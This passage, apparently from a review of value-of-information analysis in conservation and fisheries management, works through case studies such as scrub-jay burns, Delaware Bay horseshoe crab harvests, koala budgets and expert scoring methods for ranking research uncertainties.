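| The answer is right only 80 per cent of the time | 33.6 birds |
| Controlling predators first costs 4 birds | 29.6 birds |
| Later birds are discounted at 3 per cent a year | 21.2 birds |
| Monitoring costs $6,000, at $1,000 a bird | 15.2 birds |

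The programme is still worthwhile, although less than a fifth of the original 80 birds remains. If getting the same answer took three periods of trapping, the manager could use it only once, and the programme would do harm equivalent to losing about three birds, even if monitoring were free.

A longer horizon favours probing because the manager can use the answer more often, and in the final period there is no reason to probe. Discounting makes probing less attractive. With two periods, controlling predators first beats restoring the water first if the discount factor λ is above 4 / 8.8 = 0.45, which over five years means a discount rate below about 17 per cent a year. At ordinary rates, the delay and accuracy of the result matter more here than discounting.

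Averages are a poor guide if a probing action could do permanent damage. A manager would be right to refuse an experiment that might wipe out the birds, and the model should include that possibility as a state from which the population can't recover. Trying the new action on part of the system is often safer. If ten similar wetlands have the same problem, trapping at one of them means four fewer birds, and the result can guide the next choice at all ten. *Two-step adaptive management for choosing between two management actions* (Moore, Walker and colleagues, 2017) uses a model with two time steps to give managers simple guidance on when to consider a new action and how much effort to spend trying it.

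The agency must also be free to change its plans. If it has signed a twenty-year water contract, the manager may learn a great deal from the first five years but be unable to act on it.

### Burning scrub for the Florida scrub-jay

Williams and Johnson tested their 2018 method on the Florida scrub-jay, a threatened bird whose shrubland habitat needs frequent fire. The jays do best where the scrub is 120 to 170 centimetres tall. Each year the manager can leave a site alone, burn it in the routine way, or burn it intensively at greater expense. The two hypotheses differ on whether the intensive burn is more effective than the routine one. The score is the birds' demographic performance over 2,000 time steps, minus the cost of the burns.

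The outcome for the jays depends heavily on whether intensive burns are more effective. Starting from tall scrub, the best policy scores 766.5 if they are and 638.7 if they are not. With equal weights on the two possibilities, a manager who knew the answer would average 702.6. A manager who starts out unsure and follows the active policy can expect 700.2, so the EVPI is only 2.4, or 0.3 per cent. The EVPI was below 1 per cent for every state of the scrub and every set of weights.

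The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is low because the unsure manager already burns tall scrub intensively. This is the best action if intensive burns are more effective, and it wastes only a little money if they are not. For the scrub types that resist fire, an intensive burn could be the best choice even when the manager put a weight of only 0.002 on intensive burns being more effective. The long horizon probably also lowers the EVPI, since a manager who settles the question early has most of the 2,000 steps left to use the answer.

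Williams and Johnson also calculated the EVSI of watching one intensive burn at another site before deciding what to do at this one. It was far below the EVPI because the two hypotheses predict such similar ranges of results that one fire would give little evidence for either over the other. The EVPI was highest for tall scrub, but the EVSI was highest for short scrub with little bare ground, so the experiment was not most useful in the state where knowledge would be worth most.

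They then asked whether to survey the scrub every year or every second year. Some of the calculated values of the extra survey are negative. For short scrub with little bare ground and equal weights, for example, the score is 702.35 with annual surveys and 705.11 without the extra one. This does not breach Good's theorem, because the first figure is for one particular finding and the second is an average over everything the manager might have found. The first score is lower because the survey found the scrub in poor condition, not because surveying made the outcome worse. In long simulations, annual surveys did only slightly better because scrub changes slowly.

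### Horseshoe crabs and red knots

Red knots are shorebirds that stop at Delaware Bay, on the east coast of the United States, during spring migration and feed on horseshoe crab eggs. Fishers catch the crabs for bait. Since the 2013 season, the Atlantic States Marine Fisheries Commission has used an adaptive framework to set the crab harvest. Experts disagreed about how strongly the crabs affect the birds, so the framework included competing models. *Implementation of a framework for multi-species, multi-objective adaptive management in Delaware Bay* describes how the team first weighted the models by stakeholders' confidence in them and planned to revise the weights as monitoring data arrived.

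In *Evaluating a multispecies adaptive management framework*, Smith, McGowan and colleagues (2013) simulated this system with active adaptive management. The expected crab harvest and number of red knots were similar whether or not the managers knew the true model. The best harvest depended on how many crabs and birds there were, regardless of the relationship between them that had produced those numbers. They concluded that the harvest policy was robust to uncertainty about the models and that reducing this uncertainty would have little value.

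How the framework defined its objective may partly explain this result. According to ASMFC's *Addendum VIII to the Interstate Fishery Management Plan for Horseshoe Crabs* (2022), the model gave no value to harvesting females until there were 81,900 red knots or 11.2 million female crabs. Neither population reached its threshold between 2013 and 2022, and the model selected the same one of five possible harvest packages every year: 500,000 males and no females. When a threshold rules out female harvest, changing the weights on the models has little effect on which package is selected.

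Because harvest limits stayed the same for ten years, managers also got little evidence about the effects of harvesting females. The peer reviewers in ASMFC's *2021 Revision to the Adaptive Resource Management Framework and Peer Review Report* (2022) noted that nobody had updated the model weights. If Smith and colleagues were right, not updating them did little harm, but for a decade managers used the framework to adjust to animal counts without testing its hypotheses.

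The revision replaced the competing red knot models with one population model, whose estimates of survival and reproduction change as new data come in. It also replaced the five harvest packages with a continuous scale of up to 500,000 males and 210,000 females, and separated the decision on females from the one on males. ASMFC sets the harvest from new counts each year. It plans to update the model's parameters every three years and revise the whole framework every nine or ten, about one crab generation. Data take two years to affect a harvest. An experiment with female harvest would therefore be slow to show its full effect on the crabs, and even slower to show its effect on the birds.

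The low value of information found in 2013 may not apply to the new model. The ASMFC reviewers found signs that uncertainty about survival and reproduction in both species affects the harvest decision. They recommended an EVPI analysis as a long-term task and suggested dividing continuous quantities into "high" and "low" values to make the analysis manageable.

The revised framework also scores outcomes differently. It gives the harvest and the red knots a utility each, and calculates

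annual reward = harvest utility + red knot utility + (harvest utility × red knot utility).

If both utilities are 0.5, the reward is 1.25. If the red knot utility is zero, a harvest utility of 0.5 still gives a reward of 0.5, so the model can recommend harvesting females when the birds are scarce. The reviewers warned that this might not reflect what stakeholders wanted in 2009. The management board has refused every female harvest since November 2022. SeafoodSource's *ASMFC bans female horseshoe crab bait harvest in Delaware Bay* reports that one rejected recommendation was for 175,000 females. ASMFC's *Horseshoe Crab Board Sets Male-Only Bait Harvest Specifications for Horseshoe Crabs* announces that the limits for 2026 and 2027 are again 500,000 males and no females.

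Some opponents dispute the science. *Fisheries commission urged to maintain prohibition on female crab harvest*, a statement by the campaign group Defenders of Wildlife, cites a review by a Dr. Shoemaker, who found that the model predicts more red knots even if every crab vanished from the bay. He also objected that the model leaves out the number of eggs on the beaches. The peer reviewers had judged the model suitable for setting harvests and agreed that egg counts were difficult to use, though they wanted more work on them. If the critics are right, the important uncertainty is about the model's structure, and an EVPI analysis that varied only survival and reproduction rates would miss it.

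The board also wanted the framework to match stakeholders' values better. Compass Resource Management's *Delaware Bay Horseshoe Crab Adaptive Resource Management Framework Stakeholder Engagement Final Report* (2026) describes meetings with 14 representatives of fishers, bait dealers, the biomedical industry and conservation groups. They agreed to value one female crab as bait at 2.65 males instead of two, and to adopt a red knot utility that rises more gradually above present numbers. They also accepted, some only for now, a rule proposed in ASMFC's *Committee Recommendations on Utility, Reward, and Harvest Policy Functions* (2026) that would bar female harvest if there were fewer than 7 million females. The latest estimate is about 19 million, so the rule would take effect only if the number fell by about 63 per cent. Even with these changes, three of the 11 people who answered a poll opposed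 following the model if it recommended a female harvest.

### Experiments in an Australian woodland

In these wildlife cases, knowing the right model would have added very little. Morris, Runge and Vesk (2017), in *The value of information for woodland management*, found that it would add more in Australia's Box-Ironbark forests and woodlands. They used a state–transition model, which divides the forest into types and gives the probability that each type will change into another under each form of management. The managers could leave the forest alone, allow limited harvesting and firewood removal, or remove some trees to improve the habitat (ecological thinning).

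At the start, 19 per cent of the forest was in a desirable state. 150 years of the best management that present knowledge allows would raise the average to 35 per cent, and resolving all the uncertainty would raise it to 42 per cent. The abstract gives the gain from resolving the uncertainty as 19 percentage points, but the difference between 35 and 42 is seven. A seven-point gain would still mean a fifth more forest in a desirable state than managers could expect without the information. Resolving the uncertainty about a single parameter would be worth almost two-thirds as much as resolving all of it, so a quite narrow programme could capture most of the value.

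The value of information rose with the number of management options. With only one option, learning has no value because it cannot change the decision, and each further option gives managers another way to respond to what they learn. A new option tends to raise the value of learning if it is much better than the others under some hypotheses and much worse under others, which was not true of the nesting islands.

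Morris and colleagues also compared the cost-effectiveness of different ways to learn. Monitoring would be most cost-effective in low-density regrowth rather than in the forest states managers most wanted. Although managers understood ecological thinning least, the most cost-effective experiment would test no management. One likely reason is that leaving plots alone is cheap. The results would also show how fast the forest recovers unaided, which managers need to know to judge whether any intervention is worth its cost.

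## Ranking uncertainties without a full model

The woodland calculation relied on a model of how each type of forest responds to each kind of management. Most teams lack such a model when they first meet, which is often when they must decide what to study. The crane specialists shortened their list of explanations by keeping the most plausible ones, but as the food shortage on the refuge showed, a plausible explanation may not be worth testing. Scoring methods let a team take the management decision into account at this early stage, without predicting the result of every action under every hypothesis.

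### Three scores for each uncertainty

US federal agencies buy land to protect migratory birds, and climate change may make some of that land less useful to the birds. USGS's *Research Priorities for Migratory Birds Under Climate Change* (2020) describes the qualitative value of information index (QVoI), a scoring method developed for this problem because a full value-of-information analysis might not be feasible. QVoI scores each hypothesis on the magnitude of the uncertainty, its relevance to the decision, and its reducibility.

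In *Using value of information to prioritize research needs for migratory bird management*, Rushing, Rubenstein and colleagues (2020) applied the method to 11 hypotheses. The top priorities were how climate change will alter where the birds live and whether it will make bird communities more alike. Changes in migration distance and in the timing of seasonal events ranked low, perhaps because someone buying land mostly needs to know where the birds will be.

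A later workshop scored hypotheses about the eastern black rail, a small, secretive marsh bird, on magnitude, relevance and reducibility. According to USGS's *Elicited qualitative value of information scores for eastern black rail uncertainties*, magnitude ran from 0 to 4 and reflected how well theory and data supported the hypothesis. Relevance ran from 0 to 3 and indicated how likely the preferred action was to change if the uncertainty were resolved. Reducibility, also scored from 0 to 3, reflected how far research and monitoring could resolve the uncertainty. Each of the 26 participants had nine hypotheses to score, so a full set was 27 scores, compared with 224 predictions for the crane panel.

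The magnitude and relevance scores should be multiplied rather than added, because resolving an uncertainty with a relevance of 0 could not change the decision. Multiplying gives 0 for an uncertainty with a magnitude of 4 and a relevance of 0, and 4 for one with 2 for each. Adding would give both a total of 4.

### Splitting the EVPI into two parts

Runge, Rushing and colleagues (2023), in *A simplified method for value of information using constructed scales*, give the multiplication a firmer basis. Their constructed value of information (CVOI) starts from the EVPI formula and separates the contribution of the uncertainty's magnitude from that of its relevance. Experts then score each part on a constructed scale, which is made for the purpose when there is no natural measure.

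The wetland shows how an EVPI can be split in this way. A manager who restores the water has a 0.4 chance of being wrong, and being wrong costs 50 birds, so

EVPI = probability that the current choice is wrong × average regret when it is wrong = 0.4 × 50 = 20 birds.

The EVPI is the probability that the chosen action is wrong multiplied by its average regret when it is wrong, however many hypotheses there are. The probability depends on how uncertain the manager is, and the regret on how much the mistake matters. For the cranes, restoring meadows was the wrong choice under four hypotheses with a combined weight of 0.554, and its average regret under those four was 0.212, so the EVPI was 0.554 × 0.212 = 0.117.

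The black rail scores do not fit this equation if experts take the definition of relevance literally. On the wetland, the chance that the preferred action would change is 0.4, which magnitude should already represent. The experts would count that probability twice and leave out the 50 birds. They could then rank a question whose answer might well lead the manager to switch between two almost equally good actions above one whose answer had a small chance of helping to prevent a disaster. A relevance score should therefore include how much better the new action would be.

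Experts can also overrate magnitude if they treat weak evidence as a substantial chance of being wrong. Perhaps nobody has studied whether aircraft noise is driving the waterbirds away. If hardly any aircraft fly over the wetland, noise is still very unlikely to be the cause.

### Why the scales must be ratio scales

On a ratio scale, such as length in metres, zero means none of the quantity and a score of 4 means twice as much as a score of 2. An ordinal scale only puts things in order, as when a team labels its uncertainties "slight", "moderate" and "large".

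Suppose the wetland team has made no predictions yet and scores three uncertainties, using the black rail ranges.

| Uncertainty | Magnitude | Relevance | Product | Reducibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do predators take many eggs and chicks? | 2 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| What depth of water suits the birds best? | 4 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Will disease strike next summer? | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The team has some evidence about predators, and learning more about them could lead it to choose a different remedy. Nobody has studied water depth, but the manager can easily adjust it later. Disease would kill the same number of birds under either action, so it doesn't affect the choice.

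The ranking depends on what the numbers mean. If the five levels of magnitude were only ordered labels, the team could just as well number them 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10. The product for water depth would then be 10, and it would rank above predators. Starting both scales at 1 instead of 0 would give disease a score of 5 × 1 = 5, although it cannot affect the choice. On a ratio scale, the team can change only the unit. For example, scoring magnitude from 0 to 100 multiplies every product by 25 and does not change the ranking.

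It is hard to write descriptions that make a 4 mean exactly twice as much uncertainty as a 2, so a team should check whether its ranking depends on the spacing between levels. *Scale dependence in weight and rate multicriteria decision methods* (2023) reports a related problem, in which rankings of options by weights and ratings were sensitive to the scale except in limited cases, such as when one option dominated another. Similarly, an uncertainty that scores higher on both magnitude and relevance will stay ahead however the team spaces the levels. Neither predators nor water depth scores higher on both, so their order may depend on the spacing.

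Reducibility is harder to include because, as the wetland surveys showed, a study's value does not rise in proportion to how much it reveals. Multiplying by reducibility would give predators and water depth 12 each, but the tie would mean little. It is safer to keep reducibility in a separate column and check whether a feasible study exists for each of the top-ranked questions.

A product of 6 suggests that the predator question is worth one and a half times as much as the depth question, but it doesn't measure that worth in birds. Both questions could be worth too little to justify a survey. Only the full calculation gives a value that the manager can compare with the survey's price.

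### Fire in the Gulf marshes

Managers have burned high marshes along the US coast of the Gulf of Mexico for more than 30 years without knowing how periodic fires affect some marsh birds. Stantial, Lawson and colleagues (2023), in *Qualitative value of information provides a transparent and repeatable method*, used the index to decide what to study first for eastern black rails, yellow rails and mottled ducks. Experts and managers at an online workshop drew diagrams of how fire affects the marsh and used them to develop nine hypotheses. As Stantial and Lyons (2022) explain in *Qualitative value of information for the effects of prescribed fire*, the participants scored the hypotheses independently against a standard rubric, and the analysts calculated an index for each participant.

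The highest-priority uncertainties were how often to burn and in which season. The lowest were the effect of burning on predation and the interactions between fire and other management techniques, such as light grazing. This ranking is plausible because managers choose the timing of every fire, whereas a finding about predators would affect their choice only indirectly.

Stantial, Fournier and colleagues (2024) call the same scores CVOI in *RE-ARMing salt marshes*. They then planned an experiment to compare burning every two years with burning every five. The team assumed that black rails, which are rare and hard to detect, occupy 30 per cent of sites and that a single survey of an occupied site would find them 10 per cent of the time. In simulations, surveying 375 points eight times each, or 3,000 surveys in total, gave a better than 75 per cent chance of detecting a medium or large difference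 between the two intervals. A small difference would probably still go undetected. Scoring reducibility from 0 to 3 does not replace this calculation of how much surveying is needed.

The team also built a Bayesian network from the estimates of 20 experts. In that network, finding black rails in a marsh gave almost no information about how long ago the marsh had burned. Stantial, Fournier and colleagues interpret this as uncertainty about the effect of burning frequency. But the result could also mean that the experts expect burning frequency to make little difference, in which case an experiment would be worth much less. To tell these apart, the team would need each expert's predictions under the competing hypotheses, which scoring was meant to avoid collecting.

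### Farmers and their advisors around Chesapeake Bay

The scores can also cover assumptions about human behaviour. One Nature Conservancy strategy is to promote conservation practices to farmers in the Chesapeake Bay watershed through the industry advisors who already work with them. Martin, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Using constructed value of information to evaluate research needs*, identified seven such assumptions that the strategy depends on.

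The team reviewed what was known about each assumption and scored it for evidence, which measures the magnitude and quality of the uncertainty, and for relevance. In this study, relevance meant how much actions that might reduce the uncertainty would improve the outcomes the team wanted, so it included the size of the benefit. The team scored both on ratio scales and multiplied the scores to get the CVOI. Reducibility covered the time and resources a study would need and how reliable its conclusions would be. The team scored it on an ordinal scale and plotted it against the CVOI instead of multiplying the two.

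The three priorities were how to make conservation incentives part of the advisors' business models, which incentive farmers would accept, and how to ensure that farmers keep up the practices. These seem to depend on one another, because an incentive that advisors will not promote achieves little even if farmers would accept it.

Martin, Fisher and colleagues scored the assumptions individually, which can be a problem when several have to hold at once. For example, the food and predator surveys of the second wetland could be worthless separately but valuable together. An expert who correctly scored those two questions one at a time would give both a relevance of zero. When assumptions depend on each other, the team should also score the likely combinations.

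### From scores to a decision tree

Scoring can also help a team stop researching and make a choice. *Using constructed value of information to identify key uncertainties* (Keating‐Elske, Glasier and Burns, 2026) describes a two-round workshop on the Curiously Isolated Hairstreak, an endangered butterfly. In the first round, participants saw their problem as whether to act or wait for more data, with several objectives to satisfy, and used CVOI to find the uncertainties that mattered most. In the second, they treated the problem as a choice between risks and analysed it with decision trees.

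A decision tree is a diagram with a branch for each action and further branches for each possible outcome of an uncertain event. The analyst assigns a probability to each uncertain branch and a score to each end point, then works backwards to find each action's expected value. For the frogs, the tree would have one branch for leaving them alone and one for moving them, and the moving branch would split according to whether the new site had the fungus.

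Each uncertainty with two possible outcomes can double the number of end points in a decision tree, so an action has up to 1,024 (2¹⁰) end points with ten uncertainties but at most four with two. Dropping low-scoring uncertainties in the first round therefore keeps the second round's analysis manageable, but it also makes first-round mistakes hard to notice, because dropped uncertainties no longer appear in the tree. Before relying on the result, the team could add back the highest-scoring uncertainty it dropped and see whether the preferred action changes.

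Keating‐Elske and colleagues argue that the approach can reduce "analysis paralysis" and lead to timely action. The workshop is a useful demonstration, but one case cannot show whether the butterfly's managers would have decided more slowly or differently without the scores.

### Whether the scores agree with a full analysis

The most direct test would be to have experts score a set of uncertainties and compare their ranking with the ranking by partial EVPI. Such evidence seems to be lacking. The crane figures allow a limited check, because the partial EVPI of each hypothesis there equals its prior weight times the regret of restoring meadows. The last column of the table rounds the weights to a scale from 0 to 4 and the regrets to a scale from 0 to 3, with the largest value of each at the top of its scale.

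| Hypothesis for the nest failures | Weight × regret | Product of rounded scores |
|---|---|---|
| Black flies | 0.291 × 0.216 = 0.063 | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| Human disturbance | 0.100 × 0.377 = 0.038 | 1 × 3 = 3 |
| Egg salvage | 0.044 × 0.226 = 0.010 | 1 × 2 = 2 |
| Rearing by costumed humans | 0.119 × 0.056 = 0.007 | 2 × 0 = 0 |
| Too little food on the refuge | 0.228 × 0 = 0 | 3 × 0 = 0 |

Rounding changes the order little. The main difficulty is that these scores come from the finished analysis, and a real panel would have to guess them. A food shortage seems highly relevant to a decision about restoring meadows, so an expert could easily give it a 3. The product of its scores would then be 9, ranking it above black flies, even though the partial EVPI for food shortage is zero.

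How experts record their scores also matters. In *Constructed value of information with iterative scoring and parametric uncertainty* (2026), Davis, Eaton and colleagues asked specialists to score 13 hypotheses about the decline of the American kestrel, a small falcon. For each criterion, each expert spread 100 points across the possible scores. An expert torn between a 2 and a 3 could put 60 points on the 2 and 40 on the 3, for an average of 2.4. The experts scored the hypotheses twice, with a discussion in between.

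The team then simulated what would have happened if each person had picked a single score. For a third of the combinations of hypothesis and round, the priority changed in about half of the simulations. Small differences between hypotheses therefore mean little when people give only single scores. The kestrel study tests only how stable the ranking is, and a stable ranking could still differ from one based on partial EVPIs.

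Scoring may be most useful for getting a group to think about decisions. In *Co-producing coastal bird research on the Gulf Coast through structured decision making*, Fuller, Michel, Grimm and colleagues (2026) used CVOI to help researchers and managers agree on a list of research questions. In *Benefits and limitations of using decision analytic tools to assess uncertainty*, Post van der Burg, Cullinane Thomas and colleagues (2016) suggest that, for regional conservation partnerships, decision analytic tools may be better for developing common objectives than for simply ranking research.

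A quick score is usually enough to shorten a long list, or to choose between cheap studies when one question clearly ranks first. It is a weak basis for funding an expensive experiment or rejecting a question that several experts consider important. Health researchers have an intermediate method for such cases. *Rapid Value of Information Using Minimal Modelling*, by Rothery, Glynn and Koffijberg, proposes estimating the value of research without a comprehensive model when deadlines are tight. *Rapid assessment of the need for evidence* (2024) does this using information that researchers commonly report in funding applications, and concentrates on the uncertainty in a treatment's main clinical outcome.

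A wildlife team could do something similar for the two or three questions at the top of its list. For each question, it would take the two leading actions and estimate roughly how many birds each would produce if the answer were yes and if it were no, along with the probability of a yes. Anyone who has scored relevance properly has already made much of this comparison in their head. Putting the estimates in a small table lets the manager calculate the value of an answer in birds and compare it with the cost of a survey.

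## Dividing a budget between research and management

An agency that knows the price of a survey must still decide whether the money would do more good if spent on fences, traps or land. The wetland manager could compare the two uses by valuing each bird at $1,000, but many agencies are unwilling to put a price on an animal. These agencies can instead work out how much larger their budget would have to be to achieve the same result without the information.

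### Pricing information through the budget

In an invented example, a manager has $1 million to reduce koala deaths and can spend it on fencing roads or controlling dogs. Each $100,000 of fencing saves 10 koalas if traffic is the greater threat and 6 if dogs are. The same amount spent on dog control saves 6 if traffic is the greater threat and 10 if dogs are. If the two hypotheses are equally likely, the manager can expect to save 80 koalas with either action, or 100 after learning which threat is greater. Without that knowledge, saving an expected 100 koalas would take $1.25 million, so the information is worth an extra $250,000 of budget.

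The manager should not pay quite that much out of the existing $1 million. Once the greater threat is known, $800,000 is enough to save 80 koalas, so the manager breaks even by paying $200,000 for the information. *Optimal design of observational studies* (Karvanen, Vanhatalo and colleagues, 2017) defines the monetary value of information in this second way, as the price that leaves the decision-maker as well off as without it. The two figures differ because each dollar achieves more once the manager knows which threat is greater. The difference hardly matters when the values are small. In an example like this one, information worth a 1.7 per cent increase in the budget is worth 1.67 per cent of the existing budget.

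The price depends heavily on the cost of the actions. In the table, dog control becomes more expensive while the fencing figures and the uncertainty about threats stay the same.

| Cost of dog control | Koalas saved per $100,000 of dog control (traffic greater, dogs greater) | Expected koalas saved with perfect information | Extra budget that would do as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 6, 10 | 100 | $250,000 |
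| 60 per cent higher | 3.75, 6.25 | 81.25 | $15,625 |
| Twice as high | 3, 5 | 80 | $0 |

In the last row, fencing is the better buy even if dogs are the greater threat.

Maxwell, Rhodes and colleagues (2015), in *How much is new information worth?*, found a similar pattern for a real koala population in decline. Its managers were unsure about survival and fecundity rates, and about how habitat cover affects the threats that kill koalas. For each hypothesis, the team calculated the expected growth rate if managers dealt with the threats in the best way. They used a matrix model, which projects a population from the survival and fecundity of its age classes. They then put a monetary value on knowing which hypothesis was right.

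Across a range of budgets, the managers should have spent no more than 1.7 per cent on resolving these uncertainties. For a budget of $1 million, that is $17,000, too little for much fieldwork. Information was worth little because some actions were far more cost-efficient than others, whichever hypothesis was true. When the team made the actions similar in cost efficiency, information became worth up to forty times as much. That increase need not start from 1.7 per cent, so it does not imply that a manager in that position should spend 68 per cent of the budget on research.

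The koala result depends on the estimates of cost efficiency. In the invented example, any row of the table could apply to a manager who does not yet know what dog control costs. A few quotes from contractors would show whether a study of koala deaths was worth considering, and would cost much less than the study.

### Choosing which sites to survey

Many agencies have to divide their money among dozens of sites or species. They can manage some now and survey others first, but every survey leaves less money for management. *When to Monitor and When to Act* extends value-of-information analysis to this problem and works through a simulated case with costs based on farmland in southern Ontario.

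An agency has $40,000 to protect a threatened plant on private land. It can pay a landowner $5,000 to protect a one-hectare parcel for 20 years, so it can afford eight parcels. Of the 20 candidate parcels, ten have a 0.5 chance of containing the plant, because an old survey recorded it there, and ten have a 0.1 chance, judging by their habitat. Without new surveys, the agency should protect eight of the more likely parcels, and can expect four of them to contain the plant.

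Surveying all 20 parcels at $500 each would cost $10,000 and leave enough to protect only six. The surveyors find the plant 80 per cent of the time when it is there, and never report it when it is absent.

| Type of parcel | Survey result | Expected number of parcels | Chance that the plant is there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelier | Found | 4 | 100% |
| Less likely | Found | 0.8 | 100% |
| Likelier | Not found | 6 | 17% |
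| Less likely | Not found | 9.2 | 2% |

The agency would protect the 4.8 parcels where it expects to find the plant, and spend the rest of the money on 1.2 of the more likely parcels where the search did not find it. That gives 4.8 + 1.2 × 0.17 ≈ 5 occurrences. The survey therefore adds one protected occurrence, even though the agency protects two fewer parcels.

This calculation slightly overstates the gain because it uses the average number of finds. If the surveyors find the plant on eight parcels, the agency can protect only six of them, and surveys with unusually few finds do not offset that loss. Averaging over every possible number of finds, with the parcels treated as independent, gives 4.78 protected occurrences instead of 5. The full survey is still worthwhile. Surveying only the ten likelier parcels would cost less but protect only about 4.5 occurrences.

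When the budget is limited, a survey is valuable because, after a failed search, the agency can spend the $5,000 on protecting another parcel where the plant is more likely to be. If each parcel were considered alone, no survey would have any value. Even after a failed search, one of the more likely parcels has a 17 per cent chance of containing the plant, so protecting it is still better than leaving it unprotected, and the survey could not change that choice. If the agency had $100,000, it could protect all 20 parcels and the six expected occurrences without surveying anything.

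The survey stops being worthwhile if the chance of detecting the plant falls below 50 per cent, or if the price rises above $1,000 a parcel. At $1,000, the surveys would use half the budget and leave enough to protect four parcels. The agency could choose four where the survey found the plant, but it can expect to protect four occurrences without any survey. Other agencies would have to recalculate these thresholds with their own costs and probabilities.

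Delaying management can also do harm. In the second case in *When to Monitor and When to Act*, an agency has classified 20 species as "threatened" and can afford to manage 17. Each species has a 25 per cent chance of actually being endangered and a 25 per cent chance of not being threatened. The agency scores 2 points for managing an endangered species, 1 for a threatened one and 0 for one that is not threatened. If it acts now, its expected score is 17 points. Another round of monitoring would classify the species more accurately, but each endangered species has a 10 per cent chance of going extinct in the meantime.

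The team calculates that monitoring first would raise the expected score to 18.2 points. If each lost species counts for the full 2 points of an endangered species, the score is 18.0, still higher than for acting now. But the scoring treats extinction as no worse than leaving an endangered species unmanaged. Acting now would leave an expected 0.75 endangered species unmanaged, some of which may survive, while monitoring first would lose an expected 0.5 species to extinction. An agency that regards extinction as worse than a lack of management could reasonably act now.

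The method needs a probability for every site, which most agencies lack. *Combining species distribution models and value of information analysis for spatial allocation* takes the probabilities from species distribution models, which predict where a species lives from recorded sightings and conditions such as climate and vegetation. The method then ranks land by the expected number of occurrences protected per dollar and identifies the properties to survey first.

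For a single species, the best plan was to survey most of the land when surveyors had a good chance of finding the species, and to act on present knowledge otherwise. For several species, surveying first was best in only half the cases, because many properties were already very likely to contain at least one threatened species. For example, if three species each have an independent 0.5 chance of living on a property, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875. A survey would seldom rule out such a property. If the objective were to protect all three species, the agency would still need to know which ones were there.

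Choosing where to survey in this way protected more occurrences in simulations than surveying everywhere by default. The gain depends on how accurate the distribution model is. If the model gives a property a 0.9 probability of occurrence only because volunteers have recorded more sightings near roads, the agency may skip a survey it needed.

### Drifting larvae and North Sea herring

Managers placing a marine reserve must also choose among sites, and the information they lack is often about the currents between them. Many fish spend their first weeks as larvae that drift with these currents. Closing a northern fishing ground can restock a southern one if the larvae drift south, but it does nothing for boats in the south if they drift north. Managers who lack this information have to use blunter measures, such as a catch limit for the whole region.

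Costello and colleagues (2010) estimated that resolving the uncertainty about larval dispersal would raise a fishery's profit by about 11 per cent. This is higher than most of the values for wildlife. One likely reason is that dispersal directly determines which grounds to close and which to fish.

Mäntyniemi and colleagues (2009) estimated the value of knowing exactly how the number of young herring in the North Sea depends on the number of spawners, a relationship that the Ricker and Beverton–Holt curves describe differently. The knowledge would be worth 240 million Norwegian crowns, a gain of 1.6 per cent, which implies that the fishery was worth about 15 billion crowns without it. The percentage is almost the same as for the koalas, but in a fishery this large it would pay for a great deal of research. No survey could settle the question at once, though. As Walters showed for salmon,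 managers learn little about the curve while they keep the stock near its usual level.

The herring analysis also calculates a "price of overconfidence", the loss from treating one model as certainly right when the evidence supports several. In the wetland example, where the water hypothesis has a weight of 0.6, an agency that is wrongly certain about predators will control them. Under those weights, the expected result is 72 birds, four fewer than if the agency restored the water. An agency that is wrongly certain about water loses nothing, because restoring the water is the best action anyway. Gaining the value of information requires new data, but an agency can avoid the loss from overconfidence by weighting each hypothesis according to the evidence it already has.

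*Comparison of two periods of North Sea herring stock management* (2007) reviews two critical periods in the fishery and concludes that the catch from successful management was worth far more than good advice cost. This supports paying for scientific advice, but it compares the benefit of the whole management system with the cost of one part of it. The article adds that success also required an organisation with the authority to act and a shared wish to preserve the stock. A manager setting next year's budget needs to know whether one more survey would be worth its price, and the comparison does not show this.

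### Counting fish near a point of collapse

A stock can become so small that it shrinks even without fishing, perhaps because the remaining fish have trouble finding mates or because predators take a larger share of them. Biologists call this depensation. Stier, Essington and colleagues (2022), in *Avoiding critical thresholds through effective monitoring*, simulate a fishery with such a threshold to see when precise monitoring is worth most. In their model, a stock of biomass B grows each year by

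growth = r × B × (1 − B/K) × (B/K − A/K),

before the catch is subtracted. K is the largest stock that the environment can support, here 101 units, and A is the threshold, here 10 units. The growth parameter r is 3.2. Growth is negative when B is below A.

Managers set the catch from an estimate of the stock. They allow no fishing if the estimate is below 17.5 units and the full harvest rate if it is 70 or more. Between those values, the rate rises linearly. The simulations cover 50 years and repeat each combination of harvest rate and survey precision 10,000 times.

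The harvest rule makes errors more serious when the stock is low. A stock of 30 units will grow by 13.4 in a year without fishing. With a full harvest rate of 58 per cent, the model's rate for the maximum sustainable yield, an accurate survey leads to a catch of 4.2, and the stock recovers. If the survey puts the stock at 45, managers allow a catch of 13.8, and the stock shrinks slightly. This 50 per cent overestimate more than triples the catch because it raises both the harvest rate and the stock estimate to which managers apply it. When the stock is above 70 units, the same percentage error raises the catch by only half.

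Stier and colleagues found that monitoring was worth more the longer the stock spent near the threshold. Precise surveys increased the yield and helped the stock recover from overfishing. They suggest a precautionary buffer, a stock level below which managers automatically pay for more precise surveys. This would let managers save money while fish are plentiful. Managers can also reduce the risk of collapse by allowing a smaller catch. A fishery that cannot afford precise surveys may therefore do better to fish lightly than to fish at the full rate based on poor estimates.

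The model is meant to show a general pattern, and its costs and prices do not describe a particular fishery. It also assumes that survey errors are random. A survey that always misses the same spawning ground could be precise but wrong every year, and paying for more of it would not correct the error.

### Twenty threats and 976 species

A state government must divide its budget among far more problems than a fishery manager does. In *Quantifying the impact of uncertainty on threat management for biodiversity*, Nicol, Brazill-Boast and colleagues (2019) analysed 20 threats to 976 listed species and ecological communities in New South Wales, Australia. For each threat, they compared managing it with doing nothing, and scored the outcome by the persistence of the affected species on a scale from 0 to 1.

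Managing under present uncertainty would raise persistence by an average of 3.3 percentage points per species. Removing the uncertainty would add another 9.3 points, for a total of 12.6. This additional gain is far larger than the few per cent found for the geese or the scrub-jays, but it varies widely between threats.

Invasive plants such as lantana and bitou bush were among the best threats to manage now, because experts were fairly sure that removing them helps. The most valuable threats to learn about were frequent fires, at 14.8 points per species, and the plant disease *Phytophthora cinnamomi*, at 14.4. Better knowledge of feral cats would add 16 points per species for three groups of birds. The ranking of threats by the value of learning was roughly the reverse of the ranking by the value of managing now.

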